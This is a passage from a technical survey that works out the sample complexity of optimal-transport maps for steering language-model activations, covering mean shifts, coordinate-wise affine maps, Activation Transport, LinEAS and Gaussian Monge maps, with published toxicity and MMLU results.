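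Pairing improves even the estimate of the mean shift. If paired activations have a correlation of 0.8 and the two sides have equal variances, the variance of the estimated shift is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 times what it would be with the same number of unpaired examples per side. So 2,000 pairs estimate the shift as precisely as 10,000 unpaired examples per side.

Paired data do not remove the problem of dimension. For maps with α derivatives and no other structure, the standard regression rate is n^(−2α/(2α+d)), which at d = 4,096 is too slow to be useful, as is the rate for unpaired data. Jin and colleagues get a squared error of order n^(−2k/(2k+1)) in infinitely many coordinates, but they assume a Gaussian source and a known ranking of the coordinates. Here k measures how quickly the map's effect fades along that ranking. At k = 1 and n = 2,000, the rate is 0.006.

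Regression also has a different target. A comment has many polite rewrites, and the fitted map returns their average, which varies less than the rewrites do. If a coordinate of y has a correlation of 0.8 with its best prediction from x, that coordinate has only 64% as much variance in the edited activations as in y. A user who needs the edited activations to be distributed like Q has to restore the missing variance another way.

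### Weighting examples by influence

Not every comment labelled toxic is a good example of toxicity. *Steering by Influence*, the work by Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, gives more weight to the examples that express the concept most strongly. The method works as follows:

1. Write prompts that each have two possible completions, one that expresses the concept and one that does not. Average the (normalised) gradients of the model's preference for the first completion.
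2. For each example, estimate how much this preference would change if the example counted slightly more in training. This is an influence function. It compares the example's gradient with the average from step 1, after scaling down directions in which a small change to the weights would strongly alter the model's other predictions.
3. Standardise the scores z at each layer and turn them into weights proportional to exp(z/τ), where the temperature τ controls how unequal the weights are.
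4. Fit a separate affine map for each coordinate, using the weighted sample on the concept side.

For toxicity, Dixon and colleagues fitted the maps on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments and tested them on two models. In the table below, Act is the closed-form map from Activation Transport, and LinEAS, from Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, is the version that trains all layers jointly. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores about 0.25.

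| Method | Gemma-2-2B: judged toxic | Gemma: MMLU | Llama-3.2-3B: judged toxic | Llama: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.344 | 0.550 | 0.268 | 0.562 |
| Act | 0.083 | 0.524 | 0.257 | 0.517 |
| Act, weighted | 0.031 | 0.438 | 0.177 | 0.276 |
| LinEAS | 0.095 | 0.520 | 0.101 | 0.554 |
| LinEAS, weighted | 0.018 | 0.520 | 0.052 | 0.554 |

With joint training, weighting cut toxicity by about 80% on Gemma and by nearly half on Llama, without lowering MMLU scores. With the closed-form map, weighting also damaged the models considerably, and it lowered Llama's MMLU score almost to chance. Weighting failed when the goal was to make Llama write about everyday concepts such as balloons and churches. The weighted closed-form map scored 0.029, compared with 0.251 without weights and 0.035 without any steering.

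Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size. A weighted mean has variance σ²Σw², so when the weights sum to 1, the effective sample size is 1/Σw² (Kish's formula). If the standardised scores were Gaussian, the effective share of a large sample would be e^(−1/τ²), or 37% at τ = 1 and 2% at τ = 0.5. Dixon and colleagues measured an effective size between 10 and 100 for 1,000 comments in the middle layers. At the same proportions, 2,000 comments would have an effective size of 20 to 200, and the variance of the weighted side's mean would be 10 to 100 times larger than with equal weights.

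The weights also change which distribution the map is fitted to. A map fitted to the most typical toxic comments may steer better than one fitted to all of them, but it does not estimate the Monge map between the original P and Q. The damage from the closed-form map could come from the smaller effective sample or from the change in distribution, and the experiments do not separate the two.

In a second experiment, behaviour depended only loosely on n. The experiment used TruthfulQA, which tests whether models prefer true answers to common falsehoods. When the number of examples per side rose from 32 to 1,024, the average probability on true answers with Act went from 0.396 to 0.400 on Gemma and from 0.448 to 0.447 on Llama. The largest change for any method was 0.023. In theory, 32 times as many examples should cut the estimation error of a mean by a factor of 32, so either the error at 32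 examples was already too small to matter or this test does not detect it.

### Intrinsic dimension and effective rank

People use both intrinsic dimension and effective rank as "the dimension of the data", but the two can differ greatly. A distribution has intrinsic dimension s if the share of the data within a small distance r of a typical point grows like r^s. Effective rank is the trace of the covariance matrix (the total variance) divided by its largest eigenvalue (the variance in the most variable direction).

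Intrinsic dimension and effective rank can differ widely in either direction. If t is uniform between 0 and 2π, the points (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 2,048t, sin 2,048t) lie on a curve, so their intrinsic dimension is 1. But all 4,096 coordinates have variance ½ and are uncorrelated, so the effective rank is 4,096. A Gaussian with variance 4,095 in one coordinate and 1 in each of the other 4,095 has an intrinsic dimension of 4,096 but an effective rank of only 2.

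The choice depends on the method. Intrinsic dimension matters for maps that rely on nearby examples, and effective rank matters for estimating covariances.

Effective rank is very sensitive to a few large coordinates, and language models have them. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found single coordinates up to 100,000 times larger than others, often at the first token of a text. These values stay nearly constant from one input to the next, but they still add variance if the sample mixes tokens that have them with tokens that don't. Suppose each of 4,096 coordinates has variance 1, and one of them also jumps to 1,000 at the first of every 100 tokens. The jumps add 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900 to that coordinate's variance, and the effective rank falls from 4,096 to 1.4. Leaving out the first tokens brings it back to 4,096.

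Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would also raise the effective rank, but it changes which moves count as short and therefore changes the Monge map. It helps to look at the largest variances before trusting any single number for the dimension.

### Estimating intrinsic dimension from two neighbours

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced a popular estimator in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. It needs only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours:

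1. For each activation, find the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest, and compute the ratio μ = r₂/r₁.
2. Assume that the density is roughly constant within distance r₂. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in an s-dimensional ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within r₂/t of the centre is t^(−s), so μ exceeds t with probability t^(−s).
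3. It follows that log μ has an exponential distribution with mean 1/s. Estimate s as 1 divided by the average of log μ.

In one dimension, a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically twice as far away as its nearest. In 10 dimensions it is typically 7% farther, and in 50 dimensions 1.4% farther. With 2,000 points, a dimension estimate based on these distances has a random error of about 2%. The sample should contain one token per text, because otherwise many nearest neighbours come from the same text and the estimate describes variation within texts.

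The larger problem is bias, because the estimate is usually too low in high dimension, where the nearest neighbour is so far away that the density is not constant within r₂. For standard Gaussian data and n = 2,000, an approximate calculation gives an estimate close to 10 when the true dimension is 10, a little over 30 when it is 50, and only about 360 when it is 4,096. A low estimate from 2,000 activations is therefore weak evidence that the true dimension is equally low. Noise can make the estimate too high if it is spread over all coordinates and the neighbours are close enough for it to dominate the distances to them.

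Genans and Wintenberger (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Optimal Transport*, show how the estimated dimension s depends on scale by measuring the average squared distance from a fresh point to the nearest of n recorded points, for several values of n. This distance falls like n^(−2/s), so its rate of decline gives s. If it drops from 100 to 93 when n goes from 250 to 1,000, then s = 2 log 4/log(100/93), or about 38. The method needs no transport solver, because sending all the distribution's mass to the nearest recorded points moves it by exactly this average squared distance. Genans and Wintenberger tested the method on synthetic data and images. For activations, the measurement is also useful because the same distance is a term in the error bound for the nearest-neighbour map.

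For language models, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) measured intrinsic dimension layer by layer in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. Across five models and three collections of text, the dimension rose to a peak and then fell in later layers. The values were in the tens, although the activations had thousands of coordinates. Given the bias described above, these values are probably underestimates. The peak also matters when choosing a layer, because a flexible map may be hardest to learn at a layer that otherwise suits steering.

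### When the smaller dimension can replace d

A low intrinsic dimension helps only if a theorem shows that it can replace d. The first general result is about the distance W2, not the map. In *Empirical Optimal Transport between Different Measures Adapts to Lower Complexity*, Hundrieser, Staudt and Munk (2022) bound the error of the estimate of W2² computed from two samples. If both distributions are bounded and one lies on a smooth s-dimensional surface, with s above 4, the error is at most of order n^(−2/s), however complicated the other distribution is. They call this lower complexity adaptation.

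The reason is easiest to see when P lies in a plane and Q does not. Let y′ be the projection of y onto the plane. By Pythagoras, ‖x − y‖² = ‖x − y′‖² + ‖y − y′‖². The second term has the same average under every coupling, so only the matching inside the plane is hard to estimate.

In the general proof, W2² is written as the maximum, over functions f, of the average of f over P plus the average of f^c over Q, where f^c(y) is the smallest value of ‖x − y‖² − f(x) over all x. Changing f by at most η everywhere changes f^c by at most η. So if a list of functions approximates all the candidates on the simpler distribution, replacing each f with f^c gives an equally short list for the more complicated one, and the length of that list controls the sampling error.

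For entropic maps there is a result about the map itself. Stromme (2023), in *Minimum intrinsic dimension scaling for entropic optimal transport*, measures complexity by the number of balls of a given radius needed to cover a distribution. Scale the data so that no squared distance exceeds 1, let L be the fastest rate at which the squared distance can change (at most 2 here), and let K be the number of balls of radius ε/L needed to cover P or Q, whichever is smaller. Then the expected squared error of the fitted entropic map T̂_ε, averaged over the recorded source activations, satisfies

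average of ‖T̂_ε(x) − T_ε(x)‖² ≤ C R² (1 + 1/ε) √(K/n),

where T_ε is the entropic map with unlimited data, R is the diameter of the target, and C is a fixed number that does not depend on the dimension.

K depends only on the simpler distribution, measured at the scale ε/L. Suppose activations lie close to a 5-dimensional surface but have a little noise in all 4,096 directions. If the noise is much smaller than ε/L, it has almost no effect on K, however large n is. Without the entropy penalty, a larger sample resolves finer detail, so the noise eventually becomes visible and the rate worsens.

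With 2,000 examples, √(K/n) is 0.1 when 20 balls are enough and 0.7 when it takes 1,000. A user can get a lower limit on the number of balls from the data. Two activations more than 2r apart can't share a ball of radius r, so a set of activations that are all more than 2r apart needs one ball for each. In the standard Gaussian example with 4,096 coordinates, before rescaling, no ball of radius 40 contains two of the 2,000 recorded activations, while a single ball of radius 67 contains all of them. For data like these, the bound isn't useful unless ε is so large that the whole sample looks like a single cluster.

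Stromme also proves a faster rate of 1/n that holds for new activations when the target lies on a smooth surface of dimension s. The bound includes a factor of (L/ε)^(11s+4), which is about 2 × 10^34 for s = 10 and L/ε = 2. *Statistical Rates for Entropic Optimal Transport in the Discrete to SubGaussian Regime* (2026) gives the rate 1/n when one distribution consists of separate points and the other may be unbounded. The leading constant does not depend on the dimension d for the map towards the separate points, but is proportional to d for the map in the other direction.

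Balakrishnan and colleagues describe lower complexity adaptation for Monge maps as a conjecture. In the best-studied special case, the source is known and has a density, the target consists of finitely many points, and the map error falls like n^(−1/2) in any dimension. The Monge map divides the source into one region per target point, and sampling error moves the boundaries by about n^(−1/2), so roughly that share of activations goes to the wrong point. The smoothness conditions of Ponnoprat and Imaizumi also remove the ambient dimension d from the rate, but they rely on the shape of the map instead of the dimension of the data. In general, the known guarantees are much weaker. *Statistical Estimation of Monge Transport Maps via Brenier Potentials* (2026) bounds the W2 distance between the estimated and true optimal couplings by a multiple of n^(−1/(8d)), which still depends on d.

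Part of the conjecture follows from the stability bound in the previous section. If T0 stretches distances by bounded factors, the source and the target must have the same intrinsic dimension s. For s above 4, W2² between each sample and its distribution then falls like n^(−2/s), and so does the error on the recorded activations. The case of unequal dimensions, where T0 has to flatten or tear the source, is still open.

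Using s in place of d is therefore reasonable for a well-behaved map, but it makes an unrestricted map practical to estimate only if s is very small. At s = 50, which is within the range of the layer measurements, halving the error still takes 34 million times as many examples.

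## Shifting the mean and rescaling each coordinate

People usually respond to such sample sizes by choosing a less flexible map. In the running case, a mean shift requires estimating 4,096 numbers, and a map that also rescales every coordinate requires 8,192. The estimation error of both falls like 1/n in any dimension, and a user can calculate it from the variances of the activations.

### When the mean shift is the Monge map

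Let μ1 and μ2 be the means of P and Q, Σ1 and Σ2 their covariance matrices, and δ = μ2 − μ1. The mean shift x + δ is the gradient of the convex function ½‖x‖² + ⟨δ, x⟩. If Q is a shifted copy of P, adding δ turns P into Q, so by Brenier's theorem the mean shift is the Monge map. This includes the case where P and Q are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, describe the mean shift in terms of this Gaussian case and object that real activations often form clusters.

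If Q is not a shifted copy, the mean shift is still the best constant push. The displacement T0(x) − x averages to δ over P, so the approximation error is the variance of that displacement:

W2²(P, Q) − ‖δ‖².

In the earlier one-dimensional example this is 10 − 9 = 1. W2² is hard to estimate in 4,096 dimensions, but the approximation error has an easily computed lower limit, which is the sum over all coordinates of the squared difference between the source and target standard deviations.

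### How many examples a mean shift needs

A fitted mean shift adds δ̂, the difference between the two sample means. The error δ̂ − δ is the same at every activation. As in the one-dimensional example, each coordinate contributes the variances of its two sample means, and summing over coordinates gives

expected estimation error = trace(Σ1)/n1 + trace(Σ2)/n2.

This holds exactly at every sample size and for any distributions with finite variances. The dimension affects the result only through the total variance. If the user records one activation per text, n1 and n2 are the numbers of texts.

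Whether an error is large depends on the length of the shift. To make the root-mean-square error a fraction η of ‖δ‖, a user with equal samples needs

n = (trace(Σ1) + trace(Σ2)) / (η²‖δ‖²)

examples per side. Let r be the length of the shift divided by √trace(Σ), the typical distance of an activation from its mean. If the two traces are equal, the formula becomes n = 2/(η²r²).

| r | Relative error with 32 per side | Relative error with 2,000 per side | Examples per side for a 10% error |
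|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 3.2% | 200 |
| 0.3 | 83% | 11% | 2,222 |
| 0.1 | 250% | 32% | 20,000 |
| 0.03 | 833% | 105% | 222,222 |

The length of the fitted shift gives a misleading estimate of r, because noise makes the vector longer. On average, ‖δ̂‖² exceeds ‖δ‖² by the estimation error, so the user should subtract an estimate of that error from ‖δ̂‖² before estimating r. With variance 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates and 2,000 examples per side, the error is 4.1. If ‖δ̂‖² is 8.2, about half of it is noise.

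A noisy shift can still steer well. Suppose that all variances are 1 and the true shift has length 3 and lies along one direction that encodes toxicity. With 32 examples per side, the noise in δ̂ has a typical length of 16, more than five times the length of the shift itself. But this noise is spread over 4,096 directions, and its standard deviation along the toxicity direction is only 0.25. The edit therefore moves activations by about 3 ± 0.25 along that direction. It also adds a random push of length about 16 in the other directions, which is harmless only if it has little effect on the later layers.

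### The one-dimensional map and its confidence band

In one coordinate, a user can estimate the whole Monge map without assuming it is a straight line. The map is T0(x) = F_Q⁻¹(F_P(x)), where F_P(x) is the share of source values below x and F_Q⁻¹(p) is the target value with a share p of target values below it. With 2,000 source examples and 2,000 target examples, the estimate sends the 1,500th smallest source value to the 1,500th smallest target value.

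The error has two causes: the source sample gives a slightly wrong rank for x, and the target sample gives a slightly wrong value for that rank. Ponnoprat, Okano and Imaizumi (2023), in *Uniform Confidence Band for Optimal Transport Map on One-Dimensional Data*, show that for large samples the squared standard error at x is

(1/n1 + 1/n2) · F_P(x)(1 − F_P(x)) / f_Q(T0(x))²,

where f_Q is the target density. Dividing by the density converts an error in rank into an error in value, so the map is least reliable where target examples are rare. If source and target are both standard Gaussian with 2,000 examples each, the standard error is 0.04 at the centre, 0.09 at two standard deviations and 0.26 at three.

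Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that the average squared error then also falls like 1/n under suitable conditions on the two distributions. For a Gaussian coordinate, the tails add a factor that grows like log log n, which is negligible in practice.

Ponnoprat and colleagues also construct a band that should contain the entire curve, over a chosen interval, with a given probability:

1. Smooth both samples slightly and compute the map T̂ between the smoothed distributions.
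2. Draw new samples of the original sizes from the smoothed distributions and recompute the map.
3. Record the largest gap between the new map and T̂ over the interval, measured in estimated standard errors.
4. Repeat many times, find the value q that 95% of these largest gaps stay below, and draw the band at T̂(x) ± q standard errors.

Ponnoprat and colleagues tested the band with a Gaussian source and a skewed gamma target, using 1,000 simulated pairs of samples for each setting. With 200 source and 50 target examples, the nominal 95% band contained the true curve only 66.8% of the time. Coverage rose to 88.8% with 700 source and 175 target examples, and to 96.0% with 2,000 and 500. In the right tail, which extends much further for the gamma distribution than for the Gaussian, the fitted curve stayed visibly away from the true one.

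For steering, the band can be used to check whether a simpler map is good enough. If no straight line fits inside the band for a coordinate, shifting and rescaling that coordinate can't reproduce the Monge map. But if 95% bands are drawn for all 4,096 coordinates, about 205 should be expected to miss the true curve by chance. To keep the chance of any miss to 5%, each band's chance of missing must be no more than about 1 in 82,000, and a few thousand bootstrap repetitions are too few to estimate a quantile that extreme.

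### What it costs to match the standard deviation

Between the mean shift and the full curve lies the affine map, which matches the mean and standard deviation of a coordinate. For Gaussian coordinates with standard deviations σ1 and σ2, it is the Monge map:

T0(x) = μ2 + ω(x − μ1), with ω = σ2/σ1.

Plugging in the sample means m1, m2 and the estimated slope ω̂ gives, to first order, the error

(m2 − μ2) − ω(m1 − μ1) + (ω̂ − ω)(x − μ1).

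The first two terms don't depend on x. Their combined variance is σ2²/n2 + ω²σ1²/n1, which equals σ2²(1/n1 + 1/n2). The last term averages to zero over P, so its squared size simply adds to the rest. The sample standard deviation of n Gaussian values has a relative variance of about 1/(2n), so the slope contributes ½σ2²(1/n1 + 1/n2). Altogether,

expected estimation error ≈ 1.5 σ2² (1/n1 + 1/n2).

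If the two standard deviations are equal, this is 1.5 times the error of the mean shift. In the running example with variance 1 everywhere, rescaling raises the estimation error from 4.1 to 6.1.

The same calculation extends to more flexible curves. For a standard Gaussian coordinate, estimating the shift adds 1 unit of error, the slope 1/2, a quadratic term 1/3, a cubic term 1/4, and so on. With 2,000 examples, the full rank-matching curve has an error of roughly 3 units, only three times that of the mean shift.

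Estimating the slope takes more examples when a coordinate has heavy tails. For a coordinate with kurtosis κ (the average fourth power of the standardised values, which is 3 for a Gaussian), the factor 1.5 becomes 1 + (κ − 1)/4, which is 3 at κ = 9.

Rescaling reduces error when the source and target standard deviations differ by enough to outweigh the noise from estimating the slope. With n examples per side, estimating the slope adds about σ²/n to the error of a Gaussian coordinate, while ignoring the difference adds (σ2 − σ1)². The two are equal at a relative difference of 1/√n, which is 2.2% for 2,000 examples and 18% for 32. If all 4,096 target standard deviations are 10% larger than the source ones, rescaling with 2,000 examples removes an approximation error of 41σ² and adds an estimation error of about 2σ².

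### What coordinate-wise maps miss

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. In the source they are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. In the target they have the same means and variances, but their correlation is 0.8. Each coordinate already has the right distribution, so a coordinate-wise map, however flexible, leaves every activation unchanged.

The Monge map scales activations by 1.34 along (1, 1), where the target has variance 1.8, and by 0.45 along (1, −1), where the target has variance 0.2. It therefore sends the activation (1, −1) to (0.45, −0.45). Leaving all activations in place gives a map error of 0.42, about a fifth of the total variance.

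The average doesn't show how unusual some of the edited activations are. Along the direction (1, −1), 18% of edited activations lie more than three target standard deviations from the mean, compared with only 0.3% of real target activations. A later layer that responds to the difference between the two coordinates would often receive values it almost never gets from target texts.

For Gaussian distributions, rescaling each coordinate gives the exact Monge map when the source and target have the same correlations. With 4,096 coordinates there are about 8.4 million correlations, and a coordinate-wise map can't correct any of them. The result of rescaling also depends on the choice of axes, though the mean shift doesn't. Rotating the two-coordinate example by 45 degrees would turn the correlation into a difference in variances, which rescaling would fix completely.

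### Activation Transport

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues chose coordinate-wise affine maps because of the curse of dimensionality: general transport maps need too many examples. They also wanted maps that are cheap to store and run. Their method, Activation Transport, works as follows:

1. Run the source and target sentences through the model and average each coordinate over the tokens of a sentence.
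2. For each coordinate, sort the source values a(1) ≤ … ≤ a(n) and the target values b(1) ≤ … ≤ b(n), and pair them by rank.
3. Fit a straight line T(a) = ωa + β to these pairs by least squares.
4. When generating text, replace a with (1 − λ)a + λT(a), where the strength λ runs from 0 (no edit) to 1 (full transport).

With m_a and m_b for the two means, the least-squares solution is

ω = Σ(a(i) − m_a)(b(i) − m_b) / Σ(a(i) − m_a)², β = m_b − ωm_a.

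The denominator in the slope formula is the spread of the source. The preprint by Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues has the spread of the target there instead, but the version published at ICLR 2025 has the correct formula. If every target value is twice the corresponding source value, code that follows the preprint's formula gives a slope of 0.5 instead of 2.

The fitted slope equals the ratio of standard deviations multiplied by the correlation between the two sorted samples. For two large Gaussian samples that correlation is almost 1, so the method matches the standard deviation and needs about 1.5 times as many examples as the mean shift. If the two distributions have different shapes, the edited values have too little spread. With a Gaussian source and an exponential target, they have about 90% of the target's standard deviation.

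When the goal is to remove a concept, the method edits a value only if it lies between the smallest and largest source values in the sample. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues argue that the fit is least reliable in the tails. On Gemma-2-2B, also editing values outside this range raised perplexity. But because a value just inside the range moves and a value just outside does not, the map can reverse their order, which a Monge map never does. The range is also computed from sentence averages, which in the earlier example with 100-token texts have a third of the standard deviation of single tokens. The range of 2,000 Gaussian averages then extends only about 1.1 token standard deviations on each side of the mean, so an edit applied token by token would skip about a quarter of the values in each coordinate.

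The experiments compare the affine map with a mean shift fitted in the same way. In the table below, toxicity is the percentage of continuations that a classifier flagged across 1,000 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. TruthfulQA accuracy is the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the one true answer.

| Model and measure | No steering | Mean shift | Affine map |
|---|---|---|---|
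| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 4.17 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MMLU after toxicity steering | 53.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, toxicity | 5.80 | 1.38 | 1.35 |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU after toxicity steering | 65.3 | 64.7 | 64.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, TruthfulQA accuracy | 21.1 | 25.1 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, TruthfulQA accuracy | 25.5 | 32.9 | 33.2 |

For toxicity, rescaling made no measurable difference, even though the standard deviations of toxic and non-toxic activations do differ. For truthfulness it helped slightly.

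The affine map had a clearer advantage when the goal was to make Gemma write about a given concept, such as football or clouds. For each of seven concepts, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues used 700 sentences about the concept and 700 about other concepts. The affine map worked best at a strength of about 1, as transport theory predicts, and a judge model then found the concept in 87% of the generated sentences (the median across concepts). The mean shift worked best at a strength of about 2.5. So rescaling may be most useful for making the best strength predictable, so that users don't have to search for it.

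The method also works on image generators. With 2,048 prompts and the same prompts with style words added, the affine map raised the share of Stable Diffusion XL images in the desired style from about 12% to about 95%. The images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt.

### How errors pass from layer to layer

Activation Transport usually edits many layers at once. The post-normalisation layers of Gemma-2-2B alone have about 120,000 coordinates to edit (52 × 2,304). An edit at one layer changes the input to every later layer, so a map that is accurate when applied alone can become inaccurate when earlier layers are also edited.

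In the simplest example, the first of two edited layers passes its activations to the second unchanged, the source mean is 0 and the target mean is 3. If the user fits both maps on unedited activations, each map adds 3 and the edited mean is 6. Fitting the maps in order avoids this, because the first edit has already moved the source mean to 3 and the second map adds nothing.

Activation Transport fits its maps in order, but the published recursion applies each fitted map to both the source and target samples. In the example, this would move the target mean to 6, and the second map would add another 3. Leaving the target texts unedited avoids this extra shift.

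Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues compared fitting the layers in order with fitting them all at once. On Gemma, fitting in order lowered toxicity from 0.65% to 0.56% with the affine map and from 0.62% to 0.54% with the mean shift. On Llama, the differences were at most 0.03 points. All these gaps are within the variation between runs. One likely reason the gaps are small is that the maps edit each transformer block's output before the block adds it to a running sum called the residual stream. A shift at one layer therefore doesn't reappear in full at the next place the method edits.

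Editing the residual stream itself is riskier. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues tested contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a mean shift to that stream. With 32 sentences per side, shifting only the middle layer of Gemma left MMLU at 51.5 but did not reduce toxicity. Shifting every layer cut toxicity to 0.8%, but MMLU fell to 26.9, close to chance. One would expect this if the shifts accumulate across layers.

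Sampling noise can also accumulate across layers, because every layer's map is estimated from the same texts. If the 32 toxic sentences happen to mention football more often than the non-toxic ones, the shift at every layer pushes activations away from football. With 1,024 sentences per side, CAA on all layers damaged three of the four models much less than with 32. MMLU was 46.4 on Gemma, 53.4 instead of 37.7 on Qwen-1.5B, and 68.6 instead of 48.6 on Qwen-7B. MMLU stayed near chance on DeepSeek-7B, so noise does not explain all of the damage.

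Fitting the maps in order doesn't remove this noise. Once the first map has matched the two sample means exactly, there is no difference left for the second map to correct on those texts, but the error δ̂ − δ remains on new ones. Whether that error grows or shrinks across layers depends on the model. If each layer and its map together multiply differences by 1.1, an early error grows about twelvefold over 26 layers, while a factor of 0.9 shrinks it to 6%. Neither the variances nor n determine this factor, so the user has to measure it by comparing edited and target activations at later layers on new texts.

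### Fitting all layers with one loss

LinEAS, the joint version by Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, also uses a coordinate-wise affine map at each layer, but trains all the maps together. The published version, *LinEAS* (2025), criticises layer-by-layer methods because each map ignores its effect on later layers. The loss is the sum, over all layers and coordinates, of

(1/n) Σ (a(i) − b(i))²,

where a(i) are the sorted source values after all edits up to that layer and b(i) are the sorted target values from the unedited model. For each coordinate, this is the squared one-dimensional Wasserstein distance between the two samples. Training adjusts the slopes and offsets by gradient descent, with gradients that pass through the frozen model. An early edit that causes trouble ten layers later therefore raises the loss, and training can correct it.

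The loss still compares one coordinate at a time, so it does not measure correlations within a layer. In the two-coordinate example, it would already be at its minimum before any edit. A wrong correlation affects the loss only if it changes the distribution of some coordinate at a later layer.

With small samples, the loss also can't distinguish a small real shift from sampling noise. Two samples of 32 values from the same Gaussian coordinate have an expected squared distance of about 0.15σ², the same as a real shift of about 0.4σ would produce. Training that pushes the loss far below this level is fitting noise. This is consistent with the finding that, with 32 sentences, the steered model performed worse after 10,000 training steps than after 1,000.

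The next table shows the percentage of toxic continuations for the layer-by-layer affine map (Act) and LinEAS, each at its best type of layer.

| Model | No steering | Act, 32 per side | LinEAS, 32 per side | Act, 1,024 per side | LinEAS, 1,024 per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.00 | 1.60 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4.30 | 2.23 | 2.30 | 1.42 | 1.70 |
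| Qwen-7B | 3.92 | 2.25 | 1.88 | 1.65 | 1.52 |

Joint training helped most with few examples, and mainly on Gemma. Increasing the number of sentences from 32 to 1,024 lowered toxicity with Act by 27% to 37%, after which Act and LinEAS performed about equally well. On a second, harder set of prompts, Act with 1,024 sentences did slightly better than LinEAS on three of the four models. Act is also much faster to fit, taking 16 seconds with 32 sentences compared with 564 for LinEAS.

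LinEAS was more robust than Act to a poor choice of layer. With 32 sentences and edits at the normalisation layers, Act raised DeepSeek's toxicity from 4.30% to 5.62%, while LinEAS lowered it to 2.30%. When both methods edited the attention outputs instead, their results were similar on most models. A user who can test several layers may therefore gain little from LinEAS's joint training.

LinEAS had a larger advantage over Act when Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues applied two maps in a row to induce two concepts at once, such as fishing and elephants. They had fitted each map separately on 50 sentences per side, so the second map received activations unlike those it was fitted on. Up to 19% of the texts contained both concepts with LinEAS, compared with 1.3% with Act. Act was slightly better at inducing single concepts, at 82% compared with 73%.

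The 19% came from a version of LinEAS with a penalty that favours slopes of exactly 1 and offsets of exactly 0, which leaves many coordinates unedited. Part of the penalty applies to whole layers, so training can also leave a whole layer unedited. On Qwen-7B with 32 sentences per side, editing about 1% of the coordinates reduced toxicity about as much as editing all of them, and both perplexity and MMLU improved. One possible reason, based on the mean-shift formula, is that each edited coordinate adds its own estimation error, so leaving out coordinates with little real difference removes more noise than signal. But sampling error also affects which coordinates are chosen, because some of the 4,096 will seem to differ by chance.

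## Affine maps that also match covariances

Replacing the separate slopes of a coordinate-wise map with a full matrix lets the map correct correlations as well. If both distributions are Gaussian, the right matrix gives the exact Monge map and has a closed formula. But at d = 4,096 the matrix has about 8.4 million free entries, and 2,000 examples per side are too few to estimate them without further assumptions.

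### The Monge map between Gaussians

The map has the form T(x) = μ2 + A(x − μ1). If A is symmetric, the edited activations have covariance AΣ1A, so A must satisfy AΣ1A = Σ2. Write Σ^½ for the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues whose square is Σ. Multiplying both sides of the equation by Σ1^½, on the left and on the right, gives

(Σ1^½ A Σ1^½)² = Σ1^½ Σ2 Σ1^½.

Taking the square root and undoing the multiplication gives

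A = Σ1^(−½) (Σ1^½ Σ2 Σ1^½)^½ Σ1^(−½).

This A is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so the map is the gradient of a convex function and Brenier's theorem makes it the Monge map. The least average squared displacement is

W2² = ‖δ‖² + trace(Σ1) + trace(Σ2) − 2 trace((Σ1^½ Σ2 Σ1^½)^½).

For example, let the source have two independent coordinates with mean 0 and standard deviations 2 and 1. The target has the same means and standard deviations, but its coordinates have a correlation of 0.6. The formula gives

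T(x₁, x₂) = (0.99x₁ + 0.25x₂, 0.25x₁ + 0.87x₂).

An activation at (2, 0) moves to (1.98, 0.50), and the average squared displacement is 0.325. Other linear maps also produce the target covariance. The simplest leaves x₁ unchanged and replaces x₂ with 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂, but its average squared displacement is 0.40. This map's matrix isn't symmetric, so it can't be the Monge map.

The Monge map here scales activations by 1.19 along a line at 38 degrees to the first axis and by 0.67 perpendicular to that line. Neither direction is a principal axis of the source or the target. A user therefore has to estimate both full covariance matrices, because comparing variances along the principal axes of one distribution won't give the map.

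### When the formula holds for other distributions

The formula can give the Monge map even though activations aren't Gaussian. *Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation* (Flamary, Lounici and Ferrari, 2019) proves that it does whenever the true Monge map is affine with a symmetric positive definite matrix A. Such a map must satisfy AΣ1A = Σ2, which has only one positive definite solution. So P can have any shape, as long as Q is the same shape stretched along perpendicular axes and shifted.

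If Q is not such a copy, the formula still matches the means and covariances, but it no longer gives the Monge map, and the expression for W2² becomes a lower bound. Suppose the source activations form one cluster and the target activations form two. The formula stretches the source cluster along the line joining the two target clusters, and many edited activations land in the gap, where there are no target activations. This is approximation error, so more examples don't reduce it.

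### The published bound and its conditions

To fit the map, the user replaces the means and covariances with their sample versions. Flamary and colleagues assume that both distributions have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's and that every eigenvalue of both covariances lies between fixed constants c and C. They also require n1 ≥ d, and n2 at least a large enough multiple of r2, where r1 and r2 are the effective ranks of Σ1 and Σ2. Then, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t) − 1/n1,

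average over P of ‖T̂(x) − T0(x)‖ ≤ K √r1 · max(√(r1/n1), √(r2/n2), √(t/n), t/n),

where n is the smaller sample size and K does not depend on the sample sizes or d. This is a bound on the average distance, not the average squared distance, although the same proof also covers the root-mean-square distance. With equal effective ranks r and equal sample sizes, the squared error is therefore at most of order r²/n.

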